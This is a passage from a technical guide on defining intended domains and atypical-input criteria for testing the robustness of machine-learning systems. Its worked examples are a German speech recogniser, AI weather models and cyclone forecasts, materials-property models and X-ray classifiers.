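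They used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to reach further into the future. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, in hectopascals (hPa), where lower pressure means a stronger storm. They prepared five training sets:

- *Full* had all the data from 1979 to 2015.
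- *noTC* left out every sample in which pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and, roughly, all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5.
- *Rand* left out a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong storms. It had the same size and seasonal mix as noTC.
- *noWP* left out samples with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific only.
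- *noNA* did the same for the tropical North Atlantic.

They trained five models on each set from different random starting values, 25 in all. Each took about a week to train on four powerful graphics processors, which helps explain why such experiments are rare. The test storms were the 20 from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which is roughly Category 5. According to the study's *Supporting Information* (2025), 13 were in the western Pacific and 4 in the North Atlantic, and one of the 20 exists only in ERA5 because of an error in the physical model behind it. When a training set's five models were tested on all 20 storms, running each model from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm gave 5,100 forecasts.

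The Full and Rand models predicted the storms' growth fairly well, though they tended to underestimate it, while the noTC models failed to predict it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the Full and Rand forecasts fell below 970 hPa, but every noTC forecast showed the storm weakening at first and then staying above 980 hPa for five days. Across all 20 storms, noTC forecasts that started a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa were reasonable for about a day and then stalled. Those that started a day after the crossing predicted that the storm would weaken, back towards the pressures in the training data.

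Rand had lost as much data as noTC but did about as well as Full, so noTC's failure came from the missing strong storms rather than from having less data. The noTC models also matched the others on storm tracks, global weather and weaker cyclones, so a forecaster who checked only normal performance would not have noticed the problem.

The models trained without strong storms from one ocean basin did better. They predicted that every test storm in that basin would strengthen, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, noWP performed about as well as Full. The training data for these models still included strong storms from other basins and ordinary weather from the basin in question. Similarly, a speech recogniser might be trained on noisy German from Germany and quiet Austrian German, then be given a noisy call in Austrian German.

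These results don't show that an unfamiliar condition is always worse than an unfamiliar place, because the basin models were also trained on more strong storms than noTC was. Western Pacific cyclones account for about 51 per cent of the samples removed for noTC, and North Atlantic cyclones for only about 9 per cent. Sun and colleagues suggest that a shortage of strong storms may explain why the basin models performed worse than Full. To separate the effect of location from that of sample count, they would have needed another control that removed the same number of strong-storm samples at random from all basins. The North Atlantic result is also based on only four storms.

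The experiment covers one type of extreme event and one model from 2022. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn similarly, but they didn't test this. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that newer models have improved at locating cyclones but still tend to underestimate peak winds. Their study didn't remove any storms from training.

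In this study, "out-of-distribution" means outside the training data. A weather service would surely put Category 5 storms inside its intended domain, so under ISO's definitions the noTC failure would be a failure of in-domain robustness.

### What a criterion has to include

The noTC training data contained pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. A forecaster whose criterion was "pressure lower than any in the training data" would therefore have classed many of the test storms as familiar and wrongly expected the model to handle them.

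Sun and colleagues explain why the other storms didn't help. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and their pressure falls as their winds rise. Storms at higher latitudes draw on contrasts between warm and cold air, and very low pressure there often comes with light winds. The model works with the whole state of the atmosphere, so a pressure that appears in the training data can still be unfamiliar when it occurs alongside different conditions. A better criterion would be "pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics", or a combination of pressure and wind that the training data lack. The recogniser's 5-decibel rule has a similar weakness, because it treats the hum of a fan and a loud conversation at the next table as the same condition.

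The choice of comparison data can also make a familiar event look new. In April 2024 a storm brought about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a wide area around Dubai. The training data for Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast had never exceeded 33 mm there. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that GraphCast had nevertheless predicted 55 mm five days ahead. Similar storms with at least as much rain had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere during the training period, and the researchers infer that GraphCast learned from those. They couldn't confirm this by retraining the model because it would have cost too much.

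GraphCast did worse on five heavier storms that brought around 90 to 100 mm. Its forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although these storms were not atypical by the hemisphere's record, since the training data reached 126 mm. Its forecast for Dubai was good even though that storm was atypical by the local record. A criterion should therefore state which variables it uses, in what combination, and which data they are atypical for, but only a test can show whether the system performs well in the circumstances it describes.

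### A decision procedure

The company can choose its specification in six steps.

1. Write down the decision that depends on the result, such as whether to sell to a firm in Salzburg or whether to warn users about noise.
2. If the decision concerns a population that testers can name and sample, use an alternate domain. Use one for each population that needs its own decision.
3. If it concerns a condition that testers can measure and that recurs across populations, use a criterion. State the comparison data, and estimate how often the condition will occur in use.
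4. If the population will often meet the condition, cross the two and test all four combinations.
5. If nobody can list the inputs that may arrive, test OOD detection on named examples, both near and far, and add criteria for conditions already known to be dangerous.
6. If a domain test shows a drop that nobody can explain, write criteria for the suspected causes and test them one at a time.

For the taxi firm, the second step selects Austrian German and the fourth adds roadside noise. If 30 per cent of its calls are under 5 dB, the recogniser will get 0.7 × 88 + 0.3 × 66 = 81.4 per cent of words right, below the 88 per cent from the Austrian test alone. The firm's number is public, so it will also receive calls in Turkish and English, and the company should test whether the recogniser hands these over to a person.

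## Identifying and screening alternate domains

The taxi firm in Salzburg made the company's choice easy by naming the population. Often no customer names one, and the company has to work out which other domains its recogniser is likely to be used in. It can list candidates, rank them by likelihood and harm, check that each differs from the intended domain, and then decide how many to test.

### Listing candidates

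The company's own plans are the easiest source of alternate domains. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender system trained on users in the United States and then used in other countries, where tastes may differ widely. If the speech company's sales staff are already talking to firms in Austria and Switzerland, both countries go on the list.

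People will also use the recogniser in ways its instructions exclude. The "Outside" column of the intended domain description is a good place to look for these uses. It lists speakers under 18, car microphones and medical dictation, but children borrow phones, and a doctor who likes using the product for emails will eventually dictate a prescription.

New sites and equipment add more candidate domains, sometimes without the company deciding to change anything. For example, a phone maker's update to its noise suppression could alter all recordings from its phones overnight. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, point out that developers may also reuse a trained model in an environment it doesn't suit, and that warnings about its limits may not reach them. If the company licenses its recogniser to other firms, it should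 ask how they plan to use it.

Finally, speech changes over time as people start to mention new streets, products and politicians. The company can estimate the effect of two years of such change by testing on recordings made two years after its training data end.

Call logs from a trial give a rough idea of how much the list leaves out. Suppose the company sorts 1,000 logged calls into kinds, such as "Austrian speaker, car microphone, traffic noise". A classic estimate by Good and Turing puts the share of future calls that will be of a kind not yet seen at

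$\hat{m} = \dfrac{n_1}{N}$

where $n_1$ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once and $N$ is the number of calls. With 30 one-off kinds, about 3 per cent of future calls will be new in this sense. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds a measure of deployment risk on this idea and extends it to conditions that the data cover only thinly. The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts its calls. It also assumes that future callers resemble past ones, so it can't anticipate a launch in Switzerland.

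### Ranking by likelihood and harm

*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) advises evaluators at the US Department of Defense to consult experts and intelligence reports on how likely each condition is, and to revise the test data when expectations change. The speech company can use sales forecasts, support requests and call logs instead.

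To assess harm, the company needs a rough estimate of what a failed call costs. The table multiplies that cost by the number of calls expected from the candidate domain in every 1,000. The result, here called exposure, assumes that all of those calls fail, because the company doesn't know the real failure rates until it has tested. All figures are illustrative.

| Candidate | Calls per 1,000 | Cost of a failed call | Exposure |
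|---|---|---|---|
| Medical dictation | 2 | €2,000 | €4,000 |
| Austrian German | 80 | €10 | €800 |
| Car microphones | 60 | €5 | €300 |
| Swiss German | 20 | €10 | €200 |
| Speakers under 18 | 30 | €2 | €60 |

Medical dictation is the rarest use but ranks first because a wrong dose can injure someone. This ranking depends heavily on the guessed cost of a failed medical call. If that cost averaged €200, exposure would fall to €400 and Austrian German would rank first. The company should try several plausible costs and address any domain where failure could cause physical harm, whatever its rank. The table leaves out change over time because it affects all calls at once.

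### Checking that a candidate really differs

Two domains with different names can have similar inputs. An Austrian newsreader may sound more like the recogniser's training data than the farmer from Passau does. If the company tests a domain that barely differs from the intended one, it will get a high score that customers could mistake for evidence of robustness.

One way to check compares the combinations of attributes in two datasets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure for this purpose, called set difference combinatorial coverage. Testers describe every recording by a few attributes and list each pair of values that occurs, such as "landline, aged 70 or over". They then calculate the share of pairs in the new domain that are absent from the old:

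$D = \dfrac{|T_2 \setminus S_2|}{|T_2|}$

Here $T_2$ is the set of pairs in the new data and $S_2$ is the set of pairs in the old data. If the Austrian recordings contain 50 different pairs and 15 of them never occur in the German recordings, $D$ is 15/50 = 0.30. A value of 0 means the old data contain every pair in the new data, and 1 means the two have no pair in common. Testers also get a list of the 15 missing pairs, so they know what to record. They can calculate $D$ for combinations of three or more values in the same way.

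The value of $D$ can change when the training and test domains are swapped, and one case suggests that this is useful. Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, trained a model to spot aircraft in about 22,000 images of Southern California and tested it on about 10,000 of Northern California. They described each image by twelve measures of colour and brightness, with three levels each, and paired each level with the label "plane" or "no plane", which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs. The northern images contained 67 of these pairs, 8 of which were missing from the southern images, so $D$ was 0.12. In the other direction, 1 of the 60 southern pairs was missing from the northern images, so $D$ was 0.02. The southern model reached about 93 per cent accuracy in the north, 5 points below the target. A model trained on northern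 images lost no accuracy in the south, according to Lanus and Freeman.

All eight missing pairs involved planes, so the northern images showed planes in lighting and colours in which the model had never seen one. When Cody and colleagues added 146 northern images with missing combinations to the training data, accuracy rose to 96 per cent. Adding the same number of randomly chosen northern images instead raised it to 95 per cent. This is a small advantage in a single case, and a difference of 0.12 would not necessarily lower another system's accuracy by 5 points.

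A poor choice of attributes can easily make $D$ misleading. Suppose the Austrian recordings match the German ones in every attribute of the earlier table except region. Of their 55 pairs, 11 would include "Austria", so $D$ would be 11/55 = 0.20. Viennese newsreaders and speakers of the broadest Tyrolean dialect would get the same 0.20, because the difference comes only from the region label and not from how they speak. The company should replace "region" with attributes of the speech itself, such as the share of words that Germans don't use.

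Lanus and Freeman warn that leaving out important attributes, or including irrelevant ones, makes the result misleading. They describe finding the important ones by leaving one combination out of the training data, training a new model, and checking whether it does worse on images with that combination. In satellite pictures of aircraft, image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and a measure of the camera's angle affected neither. For a large speech recogniser, retraining for each combination would be very expensive.

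Testers can compare the two datasets without choosing attributes by training a classifier to tell them apart, which can also reveal differences that nobody thought to list. They take equal numbers of German and Austrian recordings, train the classifier on some of them, and count how often it assigns the rest to the right country. An accuracy near 50 per cent means the classifier found no difference, while 95 per cent means the datasets differ clearly.

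The domain classifier can also succeed by using irrelevant clues. It could identify the Austrian recordings by the word "Salzburg", or by traces of compression if they came as compressed files. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) uses a version of the test that measures how far the classifier's accuracy exceeds chance within each class of input, so that a different mix of classes can't reveal the domain. The speech company could do something similar by having Germans and Austrians read the same sentences into the same phones.

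To judge whether a difference is large, the company can split its German recordings into parts and measure how much the parts differ from one another. Cody and colleagues used this approach to set a threshold for a related measure of distance. They also cite a result from learning theory,

$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + d + C$

which says that the error in the new domain is at most the error in the old one plus the distance $d$ between them and a constant. This is only an upper limit, so a large distance allows a large error without making one inevitable. A classifier can tell most men's voices from women's, for example, but a recogniser may transcribe both equally well.

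### New to people, familiar to the model

Materials science provides an unusually large test of whether domains that people consider new are also new to a model. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) evaluates models that predict a material's formation energy, which indicates how stable it is compared with its separate elements. Each model was tested on a whole group of materials left out of its training, such as everything containing magnesium. The paper reports over 700 of these tests across three databases.

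Most models did well even on compounds of an element they had never seen. On one database, the best neural network scored above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, for 85 per cent of the missing elements. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68 per cent. The worst results were for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

Li and colleagues reduced the model's internal representation to two dimensions and estimated how densely the training data filled the area around each held-back material. They counted materials in sparse areas as outside the training data's reach. Other researchers had used structures with five or more elements to show that models can extrapolate, but 92 per cent of those structures lay within reach of the simpler ones in the training data. In one database, 87 per cent of the oxygen compounds lay outside the training data's reach. The model scored close to 0 on those and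 above 0.9 on compounds within reach.

The density estimate helps predict average errors, but it doesn't predict individual errors well. Reducing a complex representation to two dimensions also distorts distances. The speech company can therefore use low density as a warning sign, but high density isn't a good reason to skip a test.

More training data from the original domain may not help with a truly new one. When Li and colleagues increased their hydrogen-free training set from about 10,000 materials to a million, the average error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold. The company should therefore repeat its Swiss test after adding more recordings from Germany, because the score could fall.

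### The same inputs in other proportions

Some alternate domains contain the same kinds of input as the intended domain, but in different proportions. The coverage difference is then 0, because it measures only whether a pair occurs, but a classifier can still detect the change. If the old data have equal numbers of men and women and the new data are 80 per cent men, the classifier can label every man "new" and every woman "old". It will be right about 80 per cent of the new recordings and 50 per cent of the old ones, or 65 per cent overall.

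The company can often work out the effect of a different mix of men and women without new recordings, as the earlier example with 80 per cent men showed. The error rate rises by the change in the men's share multiplied by the gap between the two groups' error rates. If a rival recogniser had error rates of 10 per cent for men and 6 per cent for women, going from equal shares to 80 per cent men would add 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points, raising the total from 8 to 9.2 per cent. No mix could raise the total above 10 per cent, the rate for the worse group. Yu and colleagues note that researchers who study changed proportions mainly look at the worst group's result for a related reason.

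Changing the mix of groups affects overall accuracy more when accuracy differs more between groups. In *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, a model that classified satellite images was right 55.7 per cent of the time in one world region and 32.3 per cent in the worst. For a test set drawn from these two regions, raising the worst region's share from 50 to 80 per cent would lower accuracy by 0.3 × 23.4 ≈ 7 percentage points.

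This arithmetic works only if each group's error rate stays the same. The men in the new setting may be older, or may call from building sites, and then the 10 per cent no longer applies to them. To check, the company can train one domain classifier on men's recordings and another on women's. If neither can tell old recordings from new, the calculation is probably safe. Otherwise the company needs to test on new recordings.

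### What tests on German dialects found

Speech recognisers can do much worse on dialects spoken in Germany than on Standard German. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) tested several recognisers on children's stories from Bavarian public radio. The recordings included four hours of dialect, by 19 speakers from seven regions of Bavaria, and half an hour of Standard German. The best recogniser, a large version of Whisper, had a word error rate of 31 per cent on dialect and 9 per cent on Standard German. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the correct transcript.

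Under the company's primary-school rule, all of this dialect belongs to the intended domain. The recogniser's performance might well drop less for educated Viennese speakers than for speakers in Lower Bavaria, which is a reason to screen candidate domains by how people speak as well as by country.

The 31 per cent overstates how badly Whisper did, because some of the "errors" were acceptable German. In a sample of 305 sentences, where word order differed between dialect and Standard German, Whisper's version never matched the official transcript but was a valid alternative in 82 per cent of cases. Whisper made more real errors with dialect vocabulary, getting it wrong in 63 per cent of cases. Human judges gave the transcripts an average of 3.9 out of 5 for preserving the meaning.

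A single wrong word can still ruin a command. In an example from *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025), a Bavarian speaker asks a device to show all reminders, and Whisper transcribes "show" as "beget". The radio recordings probably also make the task easier than everyday speech would, since the speakers are professionals reading aloud.

Results for Swiss German vary with the test. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports a word error rate of 25.6 per cent on a public benchmark for a version of Whisper with extra training on Swiss German. It also cites rates of 17.5 and 17.1 per cent from other projects, the second of which trained its model on private radio recordings. The paper names two problems that can distort such comparisons: contamination, where the training data includes test material, and mismatched conventions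 for transcribing speech.

Conventions matter especially here because Swiss German has no standard spelling. In *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, Dolev and Lutz (2024) tested Whisper on three datasets and surveyed 28 people. They judged it usable for Swiss German as long as the user wants Standard German output. The company therefore has to specify the output along with the domain, or its Swiss figure won't mean much.

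Existing recordings may also cover less than a domain's name suggests. *GRASS*, a collection of Austrian speech from Graz, has about 30 hours by 38 speakers. According to *Using Kaldi for Automatic Speech Recognition of Conversational Austrian German* (2023), all of them were born in eastern Austria, had lived in a city for years and had a degree. The researchers deliberately chose similar speakers because conversational speech varies so much with region and education. If the company tests on these recordings, it should call the domain "educated urban speech from eastern Austria", which excludes Salzburg, in the west.

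### Domains that leave misleading shortcuts intact

A domain can differ from the training data in many ways and still fail to expose a serious weakness. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a 2025 article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a model that researchers trained on lung images to recognise a collapsed lung. Many images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a clue.

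Suppose that 90 per cent of collapsed-lung images show a tube, both at the hospital that supplied the training data and at a second hospital with different scanners and patients. A model that detects only tubes will find 90 per cent of collapsed lungs at both hospitals and appear robust. But it will miss every collapsed lung in an emergency department that takes its images before treatment, because no tubes have been inserted yet.

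*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), calls a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test reliance on such shortcuts but leaves them intact, as the second hospital does. They derived the conditions under which a shift reveals this reliance, examined the leading OOD datasets, and concluded that most are probably misspecified. They suggest looking for events that break old associations, such as a pandemic.

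If the second hospital is the one buying the model, however, 90 per cent is the right figure for it. The test is misleading only when someone uses it to support a claim about hospitals in general. A company that wants to make that claim needs to test the model in at least one domain where the shortcut fails.

The speech company's recogniser may also have learned a shortcut. If all its landline training recordings came from an insurer's call centre, it may favour insurance vocabulary on any landline call. Taxi bookings by landline would test for this, but calls to the insurer's Austrian branch would not, because the association still holds there. A coverage check that includes topic and channel as attributes would reveal the problem, because it would list "landline, taxi booking" as a missing pair.

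### Whether one result predicts another

Researchers once had good reason to hope that ordinary performance would predict OOD performance. Work by Taori and colleagues in 2020 and by Miller and colleagues in 2021 found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tended to have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. With accuracy on familiar data $A_{\text{in}}$ and on unfamiliar data $A_{\text{out}}$, the models lie close to a line

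$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{out}})$

where $a$ is a constant and $\Phi^{-1}$ is a function that stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. The pattern became known as "accuracy on the line". Even where it holds, it mostly helps with choosing between models. A company with one recogniser can't read off its Austrian score, because it would first need results from many other models to locate the line.

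Later comparisons of more varied models found real datasets where the relationship was weak or even negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, then showed that a strong overall relationship can hide a negative one within part of the data. They trained 1,800 models to tell whether chest X-rays from four collections showed any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across models, accuracy on the familiar and unfamiliar X-rays had a correlation of 0.86. But for a subset of 55,000 of the unfamiliar X-rays, or 77 per cent, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on these. The patients affected included those with conditions of the lining around the lungs.

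One objection is that the researchers searched for a subset with this property. To address this, they used one group of models to choose the X-rays and another to measure the correlation. The result also held, though it was weaker, when the two groups had different designs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the X-rays that models most often got wrong had a correlation near 0. The search worked less well on a set of drawings and photographs of objects, where the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 6 per cent of the test images.

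These checks make it unlikely that the reversal is an accident of selection. No hospital would receive exactly this subset of patients, though, and the 0.86 still holds for the fifth collection as a whole. A hospital choosing between two models should therefore compare them separately for each important group of patients. Selecting the test images furthest from the training data consistently missed the negative correlations.

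Results also transfer poorly from one alternate domain to another, as Boglioni and colleagues found for language models. In the materials study, the neural network that did best on familiar data also did best on several easy elements. But on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, a simple decision-tree method that had done worse on familiar data came first or second. In the Bavarian tests, Blaschke and colleagues found that a version of Whisper with extra training on Swiss German did worse overall than the version it was based on. It did slightly better only on Swabian, which is related to Swiss German, and only when they compared its output with a transcript in dialect spelling. So the company can't assume that the version of its recogniser that scores best on Austrian German is also best for Swiss German.

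### Deciding how many to test

Since one domain's result can't substitute for another's, the company should fully test every domain on which a separate decision depends. It can then test the others in ranked order until the remaining exposure is too small to justify the cost. In the earlier table, the first three candidates make up €5,100 of the total €5,360, or 95 per cent. Swiss German adds little exposure, but the company still needs to test it if it has to decide whether to sell in Zurich.

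The company may prefer to block medical dictation. It would then test whether the recogniser detects and refuses it, and would not need to measure the recogniser's accuracy on drug names.

The company can check candidates lower on the list more cheaply, without transcripts. Yu and colleagues describe methods that predict performance from unlabelled data, for example by using a model's confidence or how often different models agree. The company could run two recognisers on 500 recordings of children and compare their outputs. If they agree much less often than they do on adults, at least one is making more mistakes, and children should move up the list. Close agreement is weaker evidence, because two recognisers trained on similar recordings may make the same mistakes.

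## Writing criteria for atypical circumstances

Once the company decides to test a condition such as noise, it has to write a criterion for it, and the first attempt is often as vague as "poor audio". ISO's draft gives little help with the wording, though it notes that testers can describe a condition as an event that happens or doesn't, or as a dimension along which they vary the input. In practice, a criterion can be a threshold on an attribute, a listed event, a combination of conditions, or a score that software computes from data.

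### Four forms of criterion

A threshold selects recordings by one measurable attribute, as in "speech at a signal-to-noise ratio below 5 decibels". The company needs a way to measure the attribute and a reason for the limit. It also has to state what stretch of the recording the measurement covers. Suppose a caller speaks for ten seconds at a steady volume and a lorry sounds its horn during one of them. If the speech has a power of 1, let the noise have a power of 0.01 in the nine quiet seconds and 3 during the horn. The average noise power is (9 × 0.01 + 3) / 10 = 0.309, so the ratio for the whole recording is

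$10 \log_{10}\left(\dfrac{1}{0.309}\right) \approx 5.1 \text{ dB}$

and the recording counts as ordinary. During the horn the ratio is about −4.8 dB. If the caller gives the street name in that second, the taxi may go to the wrong address.

Listed events suit conditions with no obvious scale, such as "a second person speaks over the caller" or "the connection drops out for at least a fifth of a second". Somebody has to define when each event counts as having happened. Without the fifth of a second, one engineer might count every click on the line and another only the gaps long enough to lose a word. A list also omits events nobody thought of, and it groups mild cases with severe ones. For example, two words from a passing stranger and a television playing through the whole call both count as "a second voice".

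A combination might be "a speaker aged 70 or over, on a landline, at 10 to under 15 dB". The recogniser may handle each condition alone and still fail when they coincide, as it did with noisy Austrian speech. Twelve single conditions give 66 pairs and 220 triples, which makes testing difficult, so the company should again concentrate on combinations that occur often. Older people probably use landlines more than others do, so the company should test "aged 70 or over, on a landline" before "aged 70 or over, with a headset".

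A rarity or distance score needs no named condition. Software turns each recording $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called its representation, and measures the distance to the nearest recording $x_i$ in a reference set:

$s(x) = \min_i \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert$

The criterion could then be "a score higher than that of 99 per cent of ordinary recordings from Germany". This can pick up unusual recordings that nobody has listed. But the company must specify the reference recordings, the representation, the distance measure and the cut-off, and changing any of them can change which recordings count as atypical.

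Suppose the representation contains only speaking rate and signal-to-noise ratio, and the nearest ordinary recording has 4 syllables per second at 20 dB. A fast talker at 7 syllables per second and 20 dB has a distance of 3. A caller who speaks at the normal rate at 12 dB has a distance of 8, and so counts as more atypical. If an engineer measures speaking rate in syllables per minute instead, the fast talker's distance becomes 180 and the order reverses. Dividing each attribute by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units. The distance still doesn't reflect attributes missing from the representation, so a Swiss speaker and a Hamburg speaker get the same distance if they talk equally fast at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

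Engineers can use the neural network's internal representation, but then the score may change whenever they retrain the network, and it may miss differences that the network has learned to ignore. A 99 per cent cut-off also labels about 1 per cent of ordinary recordings atypical, even if nothing is odd about them. Scores are probably most useful for searching recordings. Testers can listen to the highest-scoring ones, work out what is unusual about them, and define a threshold or an event that captures it.

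### Edge cases, corner cases, outliers and novelties

Engineers often call atypical circumstances "edge cases" or "corner cases", but definitions of these terms vary. In aviation, EASA defines them by how rarely a value occurs, while Pai and Escorihuela define them by their position at the limits of the domain.

| Category | EASA's definition | Pai and Escorihuela's definition | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
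| Edge case | A rare value of one attribute | Exactly one attribute at the limit of its range | Inside the domain |
| Corner case | Rare values of two or more attributes | Attributes at their limits, at a corner of the domain | Inside if the designers meant to serve it ("feasible"), otherwise outside ("infeasible") |
| Outlier | At least one attribute beyond its range | Any data outside the domain | Outside |
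| Novelty | Within every listed range, but outside once the engineers add a missing attribute | The same | Inside as written, but should be outside |

A speaker aged 75 is an edge case by rarity for the recogniser, because only a tenth of speakers are 70 or over. The same speaker isn't an edge case by position, because the domain has no upper age limit. A recording at exactly 5 dB is an edge case by position, because 5 dB is a limit of the domain. Rare values can also lie in the middle of a range. For example, an airliner spends little time at 15,000 feet because it usually passes through that height while climbing or descending. A company that promises to test "all edge cases" could therefore test every rare case and still miss most of the cases at the domain's limits.

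The position-based definition also suits categories poorly, since a category such as "landline" has no place in an order and so cannot be an extreme. Under the rarity-based definition, a 75-year-old on a landline is a feasible corner case, because callers over 70 and landline calls each make up only 10 per cent of recordings. The combination need not be rarer than either value alone. If everyone over 70 called by landline, a tenth of all recordings would be corner cases of this kind. A landline call at 7 dB is an infeasible corner case, because the company excludes that combination.

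*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, uses "corner case" in a third sense, for inputs that the system should handle but that are difficult for it or too rare to turn up in a random sample, such as a ball that rolls into the road from behind a parked car. Because the term has three meanings, a specification should write out the rule for which inputs count and use the label, if at all, as shorthand for that rule.

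The category also depends on which domain the engineer is considering. In Pai and Escorihuela's example, an aircraft's take-off function has to work from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, at up to Mach 0.4. Take-off data from below sea level are scarce, so the engineers restrict the machine-learning model to altitudes of 0 feet and above, and the component around the model has to handle take-offs below that. A take-off at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 feet is therefore an outlier for the model and a feasible corner case for the component.

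The written limits can be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed a limit of Mach 0.4 on take-off, so unless the designers meant to exclude them, data that look like outliers should have been treated as ordinary. Bad record-keeping can also hide a real outlier, for instance if someone enters an altitude of 20,000 feet as 2,000. Both papers call such a data point an "inlier".

Novelties are the hardest circumstances to write criteria for. The phone on loudspeaker in an echoing kitchen is a novelty if the company never meant to support it. No criterion built from the five attributes in the recogniser's table can separate such a recording from ordinary speech. Once the company adds echo to the table, it can exclude echoing rooms or, as EASA allows, analyse the new condition and bring it into the domain.

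### Stating which side of the boundary a criterion is on

Each criterion should specify which version of the domain description it refers to and whether it serves in-domain or OOD robustness, because the same condition can be inside one domain and outside another. The expected behaviour usually changes at the boundary. Poretschkin and colleagues define an "application boundary" as the level of disturbance up to which the system should still process inputs correctly. For conversational AI, they suggest expressing it as a signal-to-noise ratio. Testers check whether the output is correct up to that level, and whether the system intercepts the input beyond it, where no meaningful output is expected.

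ISO's draft is less strict because it also lets the company count correct words beyond the boundary, as in the Austrian test. That count would be misleading evidence that the product is safe there, especially if the recogniser gives no warning when a transcript is unreliable.

### Where criteria come from

At the start of a project, engineers have no failures to learn from, and ISO recommends working top-down. They break the intended domain into parts and derive possible disturbances from each. For a self-driving car, they might divide the environment into weather, lighting and road conditions. They should describe the type, variability and intensity of each disturbance and justify the choice.

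In the 1960s, chemical engineers developed a systematic way to do this, called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through a plant part by part and applies a fixed list of guide words, asking what would happen with *no* flow, *more* flow or *reverse* flow. In 2015, Oliver Zendel and colleagues adapted the method to computer vision as CV-HAZOP, applying guide words to elements such as the light sources, objects and camera in a scene. The company can do the same for speech.

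| Guide word | Applied to | Atypical circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Speech | The line opens and nobody talks |
| More | Noise | The signal-to-noise ratio falls under 5 dB |
| Less | Loudness | The caller whispers |
| As well as | Speaker | A second person talks over the caller |
| Part of | Recording | The connection drops out in the middle of a word |
| Other than | Language | The caller speaks Turkish |
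| Late | Start of recording | The first word is missing |

Guide words take little effort to use and turn up conditions that no customer has complained about yet. They also produce many entries that rarely occur, so the company still has to rank the results by likelihood and harm. The team can only apply "more" to echo if echo is already on its list of attributes.

The company works bottom-up by adding conditions found in incidents and field data. But people notice incidents because the system failed, so a collection of incidents is weak evidence of how often a condition causes failure.

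Suppose 58 of 1,000 logged calls failed, and 35 of the failures involved smartphones. Smartphones account for 60 per cent of both the failures and all calls, so they are no more likely to fail than other devices. Ten of the failed calls had an echo. The company should find every call with an echo, including the successful ones. If there are 40, the failure rate is 10/40 = 25 per cent with echo and 48/960 = 5 per cent without, so echo deserves a criterion. If the company had built its test set from only the ten failed calls with an echo, the recogniser would have scored zero, which would have greatly exaggerated the harm that echo does.

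### Arguing that the list is complete enough

Nobody can list every condition outside the domain, so Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers for a documented argument that their list covers the inputs that matter. The argument starts with the harm that each kind of input beyond the boundary could cause if the system processed it normally. Developers consider the worst possible output first, then a random one. One of the catalogue's examples is a voice assistant that mistakes speech in an unfamiliar language for an instruction to buy something. The list should include inputs far beyond the boundary if they could still occur, and developers must justify any that they decide not to detect.

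They should then measure how much of this space their tests cover. Where that is impossible, the catalogue accepts an argument by categories and mentions *Zwicky boxes*, named after the astronomer Fritz Zwicky. A Zwicky box lists a few attributes and the possible values of each, so that every combination becomes a cell that someone has to consider. The company could use these:

- source of the sound: one adult, one child, several people at once, a synthetic voice, or no voice;
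- language: German of Germany, another variety of German, another language, or none;
- channel: one that the domain includes, or any other.

This gives 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 cells. Six are impossible, because a recording with no voice can't contain any of the three kinds of language. One of the remaining 34, an adult speaking the German of Germany on a permitted channel, contains the intended domain. The other 33 are outside it, including some that brainstorming could easily miss, such as a voice with no language, which might be a crying caller.

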